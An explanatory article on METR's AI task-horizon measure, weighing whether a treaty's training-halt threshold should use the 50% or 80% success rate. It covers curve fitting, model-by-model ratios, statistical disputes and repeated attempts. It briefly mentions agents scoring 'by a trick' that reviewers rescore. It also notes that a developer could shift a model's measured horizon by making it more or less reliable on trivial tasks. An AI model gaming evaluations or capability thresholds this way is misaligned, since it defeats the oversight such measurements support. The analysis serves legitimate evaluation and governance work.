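# Choosing a 50% or an 80% success rate for an AI task-horizon halt threshold

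## What a task horizon measures and where the success rate comes in

A task horizon measures how difficult a task an AI agent can handle. An agent here is a language model with tools for acting on a computer, such as running programs and editing files. The horizon is the task length at which the agent has a given predicted chance of success, where length is the working time a skilled human needs for the same task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and publishes it at two success rates, 50% and 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter because agents do better on shorter tasks.

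Governments that agreed to halt the training of more capable AI would have to settle when the halt begins. They could do this by writing a halt threshold, a measured value at which the parties must stop, into the agreement. The value could be an amount of computing power, which inspectors can in principle check by counting chips. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing power, so a limit that prevents dangerous systems one year may allow them a few years later. A threshold on measured capability more directly reflects what the parties are worried about. However, nobody can test a model before it is trained, so the threshold has to be set some way below the level of real danger.

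In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out that many leading AI developers have already committed to basing their models' safeguards on measured capabilities. Most tests would make poor treaty thresholds, because models now go from failing a new test to nearly perfect scores so quickly that it soon can't be used to distinguish between them, and because scores on different tests are hard to compare. Task horizons put very different models on one scale, in units of time that a diplomat can picture. Kwa and colleagues measured horizons of about 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from 2025.

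People outside the field already know the measure, which is some help in a negotiation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the measure but reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. But familiarity is not evidence that a horizon of a given number of hours marks the onset of a particular danger. That link has to be argued separately for each kind of harm.

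### From timed humans to a success curve

METR starts with a set of tasks. The original set had 97 varied software tasks that take a human between a minute and 30 hours, seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each, and 66 single-step tasks that take seconds, for a total of 170. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script. One that takes just under an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a financial testing tool run about 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics chip. A computer scores every task.

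A task counts as long only if it is a single piece of work. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems. METR counts these as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

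METR then pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can under roughly the conditions that the agents will face. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only (an average suited to quantities that span many orders of magnitude). For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

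The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, down from about eight in the original paper. METR limits the time and the amount of text the model may produce in each run. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by a trick instead of doing the work, and rescore them. Each run counts as either a success or a failure. For tasks with a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

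The last step turns these results into a success curve, which gives the agent's chance of success for each task length. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians often fit to yes-or-no outcomes:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives two numbers for each agent, $h$ and $\beta$. The 50% horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the bracket is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope, $\beta$, sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

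If the slope is exactly 1 and the logarithms are natural, the formula simplifies to $p = h/(h+t)$. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours then has a one-in-three chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. Both horizons come from the same curve, fitted to the same agent, tasks and runs, and differ only in the success rate chosen.

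The curve rests on the assumption that difficulty for the agent rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. In that fit, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This matters less for a threshold of many hours than for one of a few minutes, but it is a reason not to treat every doubling as the same amount of progress.

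### What the figure does not mean

The hours in a task horizon measure how long tasks take humans. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work unattended for two hours, a common misreading that METR explicitly corrects on its page. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a horizon of one working day might finish a day-long task in a few hours, or might run for much longer on a task it never solves.

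An agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of somebody's job, because METR times humans who are new to the task, as a freelancer or a new hire would be. People who know the material are much quicker. When Kwa and colleagues tried the method on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, a two-hour task on METR's scale would take an insider about 7 to 24 minutes.

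Jobs are also messier than METR's tasks because they involve other people and often produce results that no program can check. METR's latest tests include some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one case in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) looks at how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google, at 80% success. Horizon estimates on METR's scale for matching models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, though some of it may come from the way Naam got those estimates, which was by converting scores from a separate capability index.

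Horizons also depend on the subject matter. According to a later note for METR, horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. An agreement would therefore have to specify the tasks as well as the hours.

The success rate is an average across tasks, not the agent's chance of completing each one. An agent at its 50% horizon completes some tasks of that length every time and fails others every time.

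### Why METR reports 50% and 80%

A success curve is easiest to measure in the middle, where it is steepest. For the two-hour agent with a slope of 1, an error of one percentage point in METR's estimate of the success rate moves the measured horizon by about 4% at the 50% mark and about 6% at the 80% mark. At 99%, the curve is so flat that the same error doubles the measured horizon.

Measuring a horizon at a high success rate also requires very short tasks. The same agent would have a 99% horizon of about 73 seconds. METR's page says it doesn't publish a 99% figure partly because that would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and harder to time humans on. The author's note estimates that it would take roughly 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above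 98%, so every model would have a 99% horizon of zero. Kwa and colleagues did not trust their data even at 95%.

Kwa and colleagues computed the 80% horizon to check whether their trend depended on the choice of 50%. The doubling time (the time in which the best measured horizon doubles) was almost the same, at 204 days for 80% and 207 days for 50%. The author's note calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". It adds that the two figures are not fully independent, because both come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, and better performance on hard tasks can tilt that curve and lower the 80% horizon. METR considered what its tasks could support when choosing the two levels, and based neither on an analysis of how reliable an agent has to be before it can do serious harm.

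### The figures in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents METR's latest measurements. Public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, March 2025) reported the first results, when the longest horizon was about an hour and the doubling time was around seven months. At the new pace, the longest horizon would pass 167 hours, a working month, around September 2027. Kwa and colleagues had extended the older trend and expected this between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

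The rate of growth is better established than the length of the horizon at any one moment. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set in use at the time had too few long tasks to measure such a capable model precisely, and in May METR marked its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had also measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The November tasks are longer, which addresses the shortage of long tasks but makes human times harder to measure, since each attempt takes days of a professional's time.

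The measured horizon also depends on how METR counts the human hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in those hours included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the ordinary difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for a treaty because applying a halt threshold requires the exact horizon of a particular model. The author's note for METR lists the long-run trend among the most important things to estimate, and expressly excludes the exact horizon of any particular model.

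Using better tasks and timing more people would narrow the uncertainty but would not settle which success rate to use. METR observed in a March 2025 post that the best models could do some tasks that take experts hours, yet could reliably do only those that take a few minutes. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, noted an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. If an agreement had then required a halt at a task horizon of one hour, GPT-5 would have been well past the limit at 50% and well short of it at 80%. Both figures are correct, so if a treaty names only a length, its parties cannot tell whether they have to stop.

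## How far apart the 50% and 80% horizons are

GPT-5's 50% horizon is five and a half times as long as its 80% horizon. For other recent models, the factor ranges from about four to ten. If a treaty set its limit at the 80% horizon instead of the 50% horizon but kept the same number of hours, training could continue until the 80% horizon had grown by that factor. Under METR's method, the factor depends only on the slope of the success curve.

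### How the slope fixes the ratio

Without logarithms, METR's success curve is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task length, $h$ the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the slope. At the 80% horizon $p$ is 0.8, so $1+(t/h)^{\beta}$ must equal 1.25, and $(t/h)^{\beta}$ must equal one quarter. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t_{80} = \frac{h}{4^{1/\beta}}$$

The 50% horizon is therefore $4^{1/\beta}$ times the 80% horizon, however capable the agent is. The ratio is 4 when the slope $\beta$ is 1, 5.7 when it is 0.8, and 10 when it is 0.6. With a gentle slope, the chance of success changes slowly with task length, so tasks must be much shorter to raise it from 50% to 80%.

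The same steps give the horizon at any other success rate $p$, which is $h(1/p-1)^{1/\beta}$. At a slope of 0.8, the 90% horizon is about a sixteenth of the 50% horizon. Modest errors in the slope matter because it is in the exponent. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 nearly doubles the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. Using base-2 logarithms also makes the slope about 30% smaller for the same curve, so a treaty that cited a slope would have to specify the logarithm's base.

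### Measured ratios

The table below compares METR's figures with those from a refit of its data. In the METR columns, the 50% figures for the two Claude Opus models are the ones Cotra reported. METR's Thomas Kwa gave the 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.5 in a comment on Moss (2026), *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is derived from numbers in Barry (2026), *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR by a statistician who works with it.

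The refit comes from *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), which used METR's newer set of 228 tasks and listed $h$ and $1/\beta$ for each model. The formula above turns those two numbers into an 80% horizon. Each date is the day METR first published a figure for the model.

| Model | First figure | METR, 50% | METR, 80% | Ratio | Zhao, 50% | Zhao, 80% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
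| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | – | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | – | – | – | 3 h 8 min | 41 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 4 h 1 min | 42 min | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | – | – | – | 5 h 36 min | 1 h 8 min | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 h | 42 min | 7 | 4 h 54 min | 52 min | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | – | – | – | 3 h 38 min | 55 min | 4.0 |
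| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | – | – | – | 17 h 9 min | 2 h 9 min | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | – | – | – | 7 h 45 min | 1 h 3 min | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 | 11 h 4 min | 1 h 8 min | 9.8 |

The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies between models, and most of the high values belong to the newest ones. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same 80% horizon as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but their 50% horizons are 1.4 and 2 times as long as that model's. A treaty with an 80% limit would treat these three models alike, whereas only Claude Opus 4.6 would exceed a 50% limit of ten hours.

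The ratio also depends on the task set. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, GPT-5 has a ratio of 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 a ratio of 4.0 in Zhao's numbers. On the newer set, the ratios are 5.7 and 5.6. Negotiators therefore couldn't keep using the same conversion factor after METR replaced its tasks.

Some of the differences come from the fitting. Until March 2026, METR's code contained a penalty that made every slope slightly too gentle. Barry reports that the penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, and that removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. This may partly explain why METR's ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is higher than Zhao's. Zhao's refit also puts GPT-5.2 well ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 50%, although Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon on METR's list that month. Zhao leaves out runs with fatal errors and processes the data somewhat differently, and such choices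 can apparently change the order of the models.

Even once the method is fixed, the uncertainty intervals are wide. METR's upper bound for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the estimate on the newer tasks, down from 4.4 times on the older ones.

### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve on which the ratio is the same for every agent. Suppose that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counted in human minutes. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

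$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with an even chance of getting through Monday's work has a one-in-four chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, and failing any one of them loses the whole task.

On this curve, the 80% horizon is $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the measured 80% horizon was a quarter of the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. Ord drew the curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's curve, which has two adjustable numbers instead of one. Ord did not compare the fits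 formally and called the results "merely suggestive".

Later models fit this account badly. A constant failure rate implies a ratio of 3.1, but every ratio in the table is higher. If the difference were only noise, some should be lower. By February 2026 Ord had changed position, and Zhao quotes the revised view that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

Zhao also recounts an analysis by Hamilton that pointed the same way. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, $p = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$, where $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape. A $\kappa$ of 1 gives Ord's constant failure rate, and a smaller $\kappa$ gives a failure rate that falls as the task goes on. The best models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, which correspond to ratios of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon between 6.6 and 3.5. For humans $\kappa$ was about 0.37, which would make their 50% horizon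 about 21 times their 80% horizon. However, the human data pool people of different skill, and Ord had pointed out that pooling alone makes a failure rate appear to fall.

Zhao argues that pooling different tasks has the same effect on the curves for AI agents. For example, an agent might face two kinds of task, equally common at every length, and fail at a constant rate on each, with a half-life of 30 minutes on one kind and 8 hours on the other. Its overall success rate would then be 80% at about 20 minutes and 50% at about 90 minutes, a ratio of 4.5, compared with 3.1 for either kind alone. The failure rate seems to fall with length because the successes on longer tasks come almost entirely from the easier kind.

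Zhao proves that any of METR's curves with a slope of 1 or less, which means a ratio of 4 or more between the 50% and 80% horizons, could come from tasks on which the agent fails at a constant rate, with different rates for different tasks. The same curve could equally come from tasks on which the failure rate rises as the agent goes on, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones. Telling these cases apart requires repeated runs of the same task, and more data of the same kind would not help. Zhao's analysis of such repeated runs found no model with a clearly falling failure rate.

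A high ratio is therefore weak evidence that an agent fails long tasks because of random mistakes along the way. It may only mean that tasks of equal length differ greatly in how hard they are for the agent. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that makes random mistakes could complete a dangerous task by trying again, but retrying won't help an agent that can't do that kind of task.

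### The dispute over the 80% figure

The sharpest criticism of METR's 80% figures is also based on differences between tasks. Moss reanalysed METR's data and argues that the figures are about ten times too long. The reanalysis uses a method from educational testing that gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, plus a random part because tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

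With that random part in the analysis, an 80% horizon can mean two things. The typical horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. Moss considers the marginal horizon the one that matters in practice. It is presumably the right one for a treaty too, since nobody planning for misuse can assume that the task will be of average difficulty.

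Variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length lowers the 80% horizon but leaves the 50% horizon where it was. Take an agent with an 80% chance of success on an average task of some length, or odds of 4 to 1. If half the tasks are harder, with odds of 1 to 1, and half are easier by the same factor, with odds of 16 to 1, the agent succeeds on 50% of the harder tasks and 94% of the easier ones, which averages 72%. The gain on the easier tasks is smaller than the loss on the harder ones because no success rate can exceed 100%. If the agent starts at even odds instead, the same variation gives success rates of 20% and 80%, which average 50%.

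For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss calculated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 48 seconds, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. The best models at the time had a marginal horizon of roughly 6 minutes, which Moss admitted sounded short but was willing to believe.

Kwa replied in the comments that Moss had misread what METR calculates. METR fits its curve to all the runs on all the tasks, and never estimates how hard an average task of a given length is. In the example above, METR's curve would pass close to 72% at that length, so its gentler slope already reflects the variation between tasks. Barry agreed with Kwa. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR reports the typical horizon, but doubted that METR's figure was the marginal one either, because METR doesn't explicitly average over the differences between tasks.

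In Moss's analysis of METR's data, the latest AI model, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, had a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Barry had separately built a model of the same data that also uses the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice METR's.

Barry suspected that the difference came from tasks that no human had completed under timed conditions. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR uses an expert's estimate for the length of 29% of its 228 tasks. If an expert guesses two hours for a task that takes six, the task will look unusually hard for its length. Moss counted that error as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry calculated horizons using only tasks with measured times. Moss replied that this would explain the difference. Moss had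 already warned in the post that treating human times as exact could affect the horizons.

Kwa and Barry make the stronger case because they correctly describe what METR's curve represents, while Moss's very short horizons depend on human times that everyone in the exchange considers unreliable. METR's 80% figures are more likely to be somewhat too short than ten times too long. But Barry had not yet published the details of the competing model, so the factor of two is also provisional.

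### How much depends on the choice of curve

Barry's research note, published a month after Moss's post, examined how much the horizons change under different but equally reasonable statistical choices. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on the shortest tasks, but agents sometimes fail even very easy ones. If an agent manages only 90% on tasks for which the curve predicts 99.9%, those failures count heavily against the fit, and the best-fitting curve becomes much flatter. A flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

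To show the size of the effect, Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's handful of failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. This would be awkward for a treaty using either success rate, because a developer could lower a model's 50% horizon by making it more dependable on trivial tasks, or lower its 80% horizon by letting it fail a few of them.

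Barry then tried about a dozen other ways of drawing the curve. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, some used S-shapes with thicker tails, and some averaged the results for tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%, changes that both bring the two horizons closer together.

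Errors in the human times also widen the gap between the two horizons. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest tasks probably rank as the longest partly because someone overestimated their lengths, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Underestimated task lengths lower the 80% horizon. To correct for this, Barry added random errors to the task lengths, recorded how the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero error.

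| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's method | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| METR's method, all tasks under 15 minutes set to success | 9 h | over 2 h | about 4.5 |
| METR's method, corrected for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6.0 |
| Weibull curve, same correction | 6 h 49 min | 1 h 14 min | 5.5 |
| One slope for all models, same correction | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 5.2 |
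| METR's method, same correction, unpublished tasks only | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 5.2 |

Barry warns against relying on the exact figures in the corrected rows. In the simulations, adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Still, every alternative in the table gives a ratio of the 50% to the 80% horizon between about 4.5 and 6. Most of the tenfold gap for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore seems to come from its failures on trivial tasks, errors in task lengths and the shortage of very long tasks.

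Barry tested each method by hiding a family of related tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the hidden results. Using one slope for all models gave the best predictions. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with twelve measures of accuracy and found the shared slope better than METR's separate slopes on eleven of them. These results mean that METR has too few tasks to measure each agent's slope well, but they don't prove that all agents have the same slope.

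If the slope is the same for all agents, so is the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. A 50% limit and an 80% limit would be two ways of writing the same rule. With a ratio of 5.2, for example, a limit of 10 hours at 50% and a limit of 1 hour and 55 minutes at 80% would stop development at the same model. The choice of success rate would matter only if negotiators picked the number of hours before the rate, or if agents turned out to differ in ways that better tests could measure.

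### The gap in months

Because horizons grow exponentially, a ratio between two horizons corresponds to a fixed delay. The 80% horizon has to double $\log_2 4^{1/\beta}$ times to reach the present length of the 50% horizon, and this simplifies to $2/\beta$. With a doubling time of $D$ months,

$$\text{delay} = \frac{2D}{\beta}$$

Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. At that rate, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about 7 months after the 50% horizon if the ratio between them is 4, and about 12 months after if it is 10. A ratio of 5 or 6, as in most of Barry's alternatives, means a delay of 8 or 9 months. Ord made the same conversion in 2025, when the doubling time was seven months and a ratio of 4 meant a delay of 14 months. That delay has since halved because progress is faster, but the ratio between the two horizons has not shrunk.

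The conversion assumes that both horizons double at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found almost identical doubling times at 50% and 80% in their original data. But in METR's later figures for individual models, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew less than fivefold. METR had changed its tasks in between, and Barry's tests suggest that the Claude Opus 4.6 figures exaggerate the difference. If the 80% horizon really is doubling more slowly, though, the delay will keep growing.

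Moss projects a much longer delay between the two horizons. If the trend remains exponential, Moss expects the 50% horizon to reach one month of work around September 2028 and the marginal 80% horizon to follow in October 2030, 25 months later. If growth accelerates, the delay is about 14 months. These dates depend on the same short marginal horizons that Kwa and Barry disputed.

Measurement uncertainty can also be expressed in months of progress. At the current pace, lowering a 50% horizon by 35% equals about two months, and doubling an 80% horizon equals 3.6 months. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, equals 13 months, which is longer than the delay between that model's 50% and 80% horizons.

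Estimates of the 80% horizon for the newest models have to be indirect. The longest 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured was 27 hours. Dividing that by 10 and by 4 gives an 80% horizon between 2.7 and 6.8 hours. Naam's conversion from index scores gives 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best models on 1 September, about as long as METR's highest measurement at 50% nearly three months later. Naam's conversion probably overstates the 80% horizon by a wide margin, although METR's new tasks are harder and may not be on quite the same scale.

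Public models are well past an eight-hour limit at a 50% success rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably crossed it by February 2026. At 80%, if the horizon was between 2.7 and 6.8 hours in November, models would reach the limit one to six months after that.

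## What repeated attempts do to a success rate

METR's 50% and 80% horizons both measure success on a single attempt at each task. Someone using an agent to cause harm can often try again, since restarting a failed run may take only a few keystrokes. If extra attempts have no downside, an agent that succeeds half the time could be as dangerous as one that succeeds 80% of the time, and the choice between the two levels would hardly matter. Whether this is true depends mostly on why the first attempt failed.

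### Scoring several attempts together

Researchers who test agents use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Somebody guessing a password cares about pass@k, while somebody landing a plane every day cares about pass^k. If every attempt has the same chance of success $p$, however the others went, then

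$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If one success is enough, three attempts with $p$ at 50% succeed $1-0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ of the time, more often than a single attempt by an agent at its 80% horizon. The 80% level then looks redundant, because a treaty that waited for the 80% horizon to reach its limit would be waiting for a success rate that anyone could already get by running the agent three times. If all three attempts have to succeed, however, an agent at 50% manages this only 12.5% of the time, compared with 51% for an agent at 80%.

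Testers don't know $p$, so they run the agent $n$ times, count $c$ successes, and consider every way of picking $k$ of those runs. The estimate of pass^k is the share of picks that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

*AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. Based on those runs, the estimated chance that eight attempts all succeed (pass^8) is 2.2%, and the estimated chance that at least one of eight succeeds (pass@8) is 100%. Ten runs are too few for either estimate to be precise. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed in all of eight independent attempts 17% of the time.

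Real attempts at the same task are far from independent. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten openly available models three times on each of 396 tasks and found that pass^k systematically departs from $p^k$. They also cite a result from τ-bench, an earlier test of agents, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and on all eight attempts 25% of the time. If each attempt had independently had a 61% chance of success, all eight would have succeeded only 1.9% of the time. GPT-4o was evidently much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

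### Retrying a task and moving on to another

The same thing happens on METR's tasks. METR found that on tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, which is close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

Suppose that it has an even chance on each task in the "sometimes" group. Its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts at a randomly chosen task is then

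$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\left(1-0.5^k\right)$$

One attempt gives a 50% success rate. Three attempts give 62.5%, well short of 87.5%, and no number of attempts raises the rate above 67%, because GPT-5 never solves a third of the tasks. Extra attempts also don't help on the third that it always solves.

This ceiling doesn't apply when the attacker tries different targets. Each new target is a fresh draw from all three groups, so a hard one uses up one attempt and doesn't block the rest.

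| Attempts | At least one success, same task each time | At least one success, different task each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 58% | 75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 66% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.9% |

An attacker with nine attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success if all nine were made on one target, 95% if three were made on each of three targets, and 99.8% if each was made on a different target. The last two figures assume that the targets have nothing in common. An agent that cannot get past a particular login system will fail against every organisation that uses it, so nine targets may be equivalent to only two or three independent ones.

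The difference is larger when an operation needs several different tasks to succeed in turn. If an operation has five stages, each at the agent's 50% horizon, the agent gets through all five on the first try 3% of the time. Three independent attempts at each stage would raise that to 51%, but with the pattern METR found for GPT-5, three attempts raise it only to about 10%. An agent at its 80% horizon completes the five stages 33% of the time without retries. For an operation like this, adjusting the 50% horizon for repeated attempts doesn't provide the same information as the 80% horizon.

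But the 67% ceiling is reliable only for small numbers of attempts. METR makes about six runs per task, so "never" means no success in about six. An agent with a one-in-ten chance of success would still fail all six runs 53% of the time. If GPT-5 had that chance on every task in the "never" group, it would solve 88% of them within twenty attempts, and its overall success rate would be 96%. Six runs are too few to distinguish a task the agent can't do from one it would solve once in twenty attempts, and a patient attacker may well make twenty.

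### Evidence from repeated runs

GPT-5's results are typical of METR's data. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases, all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome. The share would be about 60% if the success curve gave the agent's true chance on every task of a given length and each run were independent. Even 60% is high because most of the tasks are far easier or far harder than tasks at the agent's horizon. On a task where the agent has an even chance, six independent runs would all have the same outcome only 3% of the time.

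The extra agreement could arise because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, or because runs launched together share a cause of failure, such as a fault in the testing equipment. Zhao compared pairs of runs launched together with pairs launched at different times and found no clear difference. But the test was weak, since in simulations with a modest extra correlation of 0.1 between runs launched together, it detected the correlation no more than 13% of the time. Variation in task difficulty is still the better explanation, because the dispute over the 80% figures was about that variation and everyone involved accepted that it exists.

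Difficulty is also partly specific to the agent, so an agent can get stuck on a task that equally capable agents can manage. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of all the AI systems together, but their model still needed an additional correlation between runs by the same system, because a task's difficulty and a system's general ability do not fully determine how that system does on the task.

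Another measure of consistency is how much shorter a task must be for an agent to succeed several times in a row. Zhao reports a calculation that Merlet Echavarría published in October 2026 from METR's data. The horizon at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs was on average 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon on METR's older tasks, and 2.39 times shorter on the newer ones. Merlet Echavarría treats this as a reliability gap, and it is one for a business that needs the same result every day. The gap is much smaller than it would be if the runs were independent. Four independent runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding only if each has an 84% chance, and with a slope of 0.8 the 84% horizon is eight times shorter than the 50% horizon.

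Zhao's model makes it possible to convert this ratio into an estimate for retries. In the model, the chance that $r$ runs all succeed equals the chance of one success on a task that is longer by the factor $r^{\theta}$. A ratio of about 2.35 for four runs puts $\theta$ at about 0.62. With a slope of 0.8, an agent at its 50% horizon then has

$$\text{pass}^r \approx \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{r}}$$

which is 41% for two runs and 37% for three. Adding the chances for single runs, subtracting those for pairs and adding back the chance for all three gives the probability of at least one success in three attempts:

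$$3(0.5) - 3(0.414) + 0.366 = 0.62$$

This is almost the same as the 62.5% from the worked example, although it comes from many AI models and a different calculation. In the statistical model, the success rate can rise above 67%, but only slowly. Ten attempts give 70%, and reaching 80% takes roughly a thousand, whereas three would be enough if attempts were independent. The estimate of a thousand deserves little weight because METR has nowhere near that many runs of any task and the result depends on the assumed shape of the statistical model.

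Other researchers put more emphasis on inconsistency. Princeton University lists as a key finding that agents often fail to consistently solve tasks they are capable of solving, with a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, complain that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it. Both points are compatible with METR's data. In the GPT-5 example, pass@3 is 62.5% and pass^3 is 37.5%. That gap of 25 percentage points is substantial for anyone deploying the agent, although independent attempts would have produced a gap of 75 points.

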